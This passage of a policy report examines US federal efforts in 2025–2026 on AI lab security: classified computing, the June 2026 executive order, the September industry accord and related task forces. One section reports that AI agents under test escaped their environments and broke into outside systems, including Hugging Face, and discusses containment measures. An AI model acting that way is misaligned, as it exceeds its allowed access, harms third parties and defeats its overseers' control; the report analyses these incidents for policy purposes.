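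The Pentagon buys models separately. In the summer of 2025, its Chief Digital and AI Office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop national security uses of frontier AI. Anthropic had already released versions of its Claude models for agencies that handle classified information. In February 2026, just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. A government that depends on private models can lose access to one through a contract dispute as well as a foreign attack.

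The public announcements of these deals set no security requirements for the companies' training sites. The Pentagon could add some once it finishes the framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 of the 2025 defense act.

The largest announced investment is private. On the day Trump signed the Genesis order, Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for federal customers, starting construction in 2026. It planned to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, slightly more than Abilene, across its top-secret, secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud handles sensitive but mostly unclassified work, and Amazon didn't say how much of the total would be classified.

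If Amazon built enough of the top-secret capacity in one place, a developer could train a frontier model there. That would closely resemble Nevo's secure site, with a company paying for the building. But Amazon plans to serve many agencies, and it would need a customer willing to reserve most of the chips for months.

### Whether the administration's supporters think it is enough

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, argues that classified computing for AI "barely exists today". The America First Policy Institute, the think tank linked to the 2024 draft order on AI "Manhattan Projects", published it on March 31, 2026. The three praise Trump's AI policies throughout, so they had little reason to exaggerate the administration's failings, although they did want Congress to spend more.

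Their main example is US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. In 2025 it was short of classified AI computing and got 28 Nvidia H100 chips. Its chief data officer called this a "really huge, significant amount" and said he knew of nothing like it on the Defense Department's other classified networks. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 28 of them hold about 2.2 terabytes. One copy of a two-terabyte model would fill nearly all of that, leaving little room to process users' requests.

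The example describes one command in one year, and the officer spoke only of what he was "tracking". The intelligence agencies don't publish their chip counts, and El Capitan shows that the government has a good deal of classified computing for nuclear weapons. Salvador and colleagues make a stronger case that the military can't get enough classified computing for everyday AI, since the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found agencies complaining of the same shortage.

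They want Congress to direct the Energy and Defense Departments to build or convert data centers with these features:

- capacity equal to at least 100,000 H100 chips
- approval for the most restricted intelligence, at the Top Secret compartmented level
- protection against theft and intrusion by advanced states
- a private partner, which might own part of the site or share its revenue
- completion in perhaps as little as 18 months.

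For the security level, the brief cites Nevo's essay on a sprint towards SL5. The citation is good evidence that his proposal reached people close to the administration, though it doesn't show that officials adopted it.

The proposed sites have a narrower purpose than Nevo's full-scale facilities. Agencies would use them to run and fine-tune models for national security work. The brief doesn't call for the government to train frontier models or to shelter a company that does, but a site of that size could still do large training runs if a later administration wanted them.

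Salvador and his colleagues model their proposal's partnership and scale on Solstice, which they say should come online in 2026. The Energy Department had given that date only for the much smaller Equinox. The scales also differ. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so a site equal to 100,000 H100s would need fewer than 50,000 Blackwells and would cost less than the comparison with Solstice implies.

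The brief also reports, citing Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, that the Pentagon was drafting "technical standards for new secure datacenters" in response to the Action Plan. If the Pentagon finishes these standards, the classified sites could have firmer rules than those NIST has proposed for private ones.

| Question | Genesis Mission and laboratory supercomputers | Classified cloud and model contracts |
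|---|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Planned for open science on Solstice, which had no opening date | Mainly running and adapting models trained elsewhere |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | None named in the order | Set by the rules for classified systems; no public level for frontier AI |
| Is isolation required? | Only for classified work, such as Mission's | Yes, on secret and top-secret networks |
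| Are staff vetted? | "Highest standards" for platform users, with no definition | Clearances for users and operators, but not for a developer's staff elsewhere |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | Laboratories host the machines; government and companies share the costs | Agencies rent computing and models; companies pay for most of the construction |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | The Energy Department, with dates, if Congress provides the money | Companies that sign, up to each contract's ceiling |

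An 18-month schedule would have ended in September 2027 if Congress had acted on the day the brief came out. In late November 2026, lawmakers had still not settled the Genesis Mission's budget for the fiscal year that began in October, and the Energy Department was running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11.

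## Voluntary security arrangements with AI developers in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company judged it too dangerous to release publicly. It gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that some early users warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that administration officials then showed interest in tighter control of AI. The 2025 AI Action Plan had promised to work with developers on lab security. That work was now more urgent, because a thief could use a model like Mythos for attacks immediately, but the administration still relied on companies to volunteer.

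### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but most of its instructions are about defending government computers, fixing software flaws and prosecuting criminals who hack with AI.

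Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process that works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks whether its model, which may still be in development, crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.
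3. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

A draft that Trump rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, to the officials the three agencies must consult.

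When the government gets access to a model, the order requires "appropriate" terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These terms address the danger that a government test site could leak a company's weights, but the order doesn't define "appropriate" or require the model to run on an isolated network. The terms also don't cover the developer's own data center, where the original weights stay.

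Crossing the threshold doesn't require a developer to improve its security. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research, which a rival state might want even more. And if a company uses a model only internally, there is no planned release date to count the 30 days from.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This is narrower than a ban on regulation, since Congress could still pass a licensing law. The order also doesn't require companies to guard their model weights, though such a rule wouldn't be a licensing requirement.

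Companies may feel less free to refuse than the text suggests. Anthropic re-released its Fable model to the public that summer after a US government restriction (Francis, 2026). A developer that has seen a competitor's model held back has good reason to cooperate when officials ask for access. The law firm Alston & Bird advised clients to watch the details of the voluntary framework because it would shape expectations about access before release.

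The agencies appear to have finished the framework on time or nearly so. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that White House officials reviewed the completed version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The framework wasn't public, and on September 9 a letter organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The White House doesn't appear to have released it since, so outsiders can't check how agencies protect the models they receive.

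### AI agents that broke out of their tests

The June order treats AI hacking as something criminals do with a model. That summer, several developers disclosed that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had reached outside systems during tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR confirmed the break-in in August. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* called one autonomous attack a "warning shot" and urged Congress to question the whole industry.

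These incidents raised the problem of containment, or keeping a model from acting outside the systems its developer assigned to it. The advocates had concentrated on keeping thieves out. An air gap helps with both, but other defenses may help with only one. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second would delay a thief copying the model's weights by months, but an agent could still send a hundred kilobytes of attack code in under a second. Containment also requires developers to restrict which passwords and tools an agent can use, but those restrictions wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive.

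Some official texts did address containment. Guo and Tomlinson's July draft for NIST classifies autonomous agents as insiders, and NIST and the NSA later issued voluntary practices for responding when agents bypass their controls. In September, the White House addressed containment in an agreement with AI developers.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it commits each company to four layers of control:

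- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

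The internal controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a fairly direct response to the summer's incidents. The accord also lists cybersecurity, alongside biological and chemical threats, as an area in which companies should monitor their models. None of the four layers covers foreign spies, stolen weights or data center security. A company with excellent controls on its agents could therefore pass its audit despite poor protection against theft.

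The audits may also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't appoint a government auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the data centers that developers rent, didn't sign.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signer that falsely advertised a clean audit might face legal action, but one that only delayed its audit probably wouldn't.

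### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

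Clayton was a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. His intelligence job gives him access to what American agencies know about foreign attempts to steal AI, which should help if he works on lab security. But the task Trump announced was to coordinate federal efforts and keep the United States ahead in AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

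The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report is due on January 27, 2027, if the 120 days began with Trump's September 29 order to create the Force, or on February 1 if they began with the October announcement.

The Justice Department moved faster, with Attorney General Todd Blanche creating a companion task force on October 13 and announcing it on November 5. His memo says the task force will guard against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can do little to stop an intelligence officer in Beijing from stealing model weights, though they can deter an employee in California.

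The Justice Department's influence over companies may matter more. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force will write guidance on how prosecutors should assess corporate compliance programs. It also reports that one of the task force's leaders said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. This would add some legal pressure to keep promises like those in the accord, though it again concerns model behavior rather than theft.

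### What IAPS and OpenAI had asked for

The administration had received more specific advice about lab security. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino argued that most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They thought China was roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so it could gain that much time by stealing a new model, and possibly exploit the flaws the model found before defenders had repaired them.

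Rosen and Covino wanted the government to speed up standards for high-security AI data centers and fund research on tamper-resistant hardware. They also proposed a small secure site for running finished models, to find out whether advanced security measures were feasible and what they would cost. They wanted the NSA to extend its existing partnerships with industry to AI developers and data centers that hold frontier weights. All of this help would have been voluntary.

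OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on the same day as Trump's order, called for firmer rules. It proposed a federal law requiring cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for "unreleased model weights". Companies would have to report unauthorized access to sensitive weights and hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release but could not block the release.

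OpenAI's proposed duty does not specify a level of security or the kind of attacker to defend against. The word "unreleased" also needs a definition. If it describes the weights, the duty covers any model whose weights the company keeps secret, including models that customers use online. If it describes the model, the duty could end once customers get access, even though the weights would still be worth stealing.

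| Request | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster standards for high-security data centers | Rosen and Covino | Partly met; NIST issued a draft with no required level of security |
| A small secure site for running models | Rosen and Covino | No public sign of one |
| NSA help for labs and data centers | Rosen and Covino | Met on paper by NSPM-11, which ordered partnerships with willing companies |
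| Outside scrutiny of models that companies use internally | Both | Partly met; developers may submit unfinished models, and the accord's controls apply during training |
| A legal duty to protect weights | OpenAI | Not met |
| Yearly outside audits required by law | OpenAI | Six companies promised audits, with no set frequency |
| Mandatory evaluation before public release | OpenAI | Not met; access is voluntary |
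| A permanent legal basis and funding for CAISI | Both | No law so far |

The NSA partnerships are the closest match to what the IAPS memo proposed, but the memo probably had little influence on them. Trump issued NSPM-11, which called for the partnerships, on June 5, only weeks after IAPS published the memo, and Nevo had proposed similar help the year before. The agencies had until October 3 to develop the partnerships, and they do not appear to have announced which companies joined.

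Rosen and Covino wanted at least $84 million a year for CAISI. That is a small sum for the government, so the lack of a law is probably due more to disagreement over CAISI's role than to the expense.

### The case for voluntary arrangements

The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should be their partner. On this view, heavy rules would slow American developers and help China. Clayton similarly told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

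Practical arguments also favor voluntary arrangements. The government has no finished security standard for AI data centers, so a law passed now might require something nobody can build or lock in a weak standard for years. Agencies completed the June framework in about two months, much faster than Congress usually writes a law. A company may also be more willing to report a break-in to the NSA if it doesn't risk a fine.

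The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that tight restrictions on who may use a model concentrate control of AI in a few companies while governments neglect weak computer systems elsewhere. This argument is mainly about access, and a company can guard its model's weights without turning away customers. But expensive security rules could also concentrate control, because Google can afford them more easily than a startup can.

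### The case for binding duties

The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* concludes that American AI is not secure from theft and sabotage and no major AI company has sufficient security. The institute is close to the administration, so it isn't looking for reasons to criticize Trump's approach. If the paper is right, years of voluntary effort have not solved the problem.

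Voluntary arrangements also do not fix the market failure that Nevo described, because a company that pays for strong security when its competitors do not may fall behind them. A law could apply the same burden to every company, and Senator Warner's bill would at least make access for testing mandatory.

OpenAI wrote that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. It has a stake in the matter, since its proposed federal law would replace state laws on the same risks and let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Still, a company that asks for a security duty presumably thinks it could meet one without being ruined.

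Congress could act before SL5 is achievable by requiring companies to report stolen weights, undergo outside security audits and adopt measures like those in RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and hostile insiders. Stronger protection could remain voluntary, with federal help, until NIST finishes a standard. This wouldn't deter the strongest states for now, but it would give every lab a minimum to meet.

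| Question | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Developers may submit unfinished models; it doesn't cover training sites | Companies monitor models during training; it doesn't cover site security |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | Adversaries and criminals, with no level of capability | None named |
| Is isolation required? | No | No |
| Are staff vetted? | "Insider-risk" terms for government access; nothing for lab staff | No |
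| What does the state fund, host or run? | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nothing |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | Agencies, with dates but no new money; developers can decline | Nobody by law |

The accord's signers accepted that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, but Clayton has said he will examine existing law and what Congress could do. He cited finance as a model, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk. Those regulators can also punish the firms they supervise, but neither the order nor the accord gives anyone the power to punish a lab for poor security.
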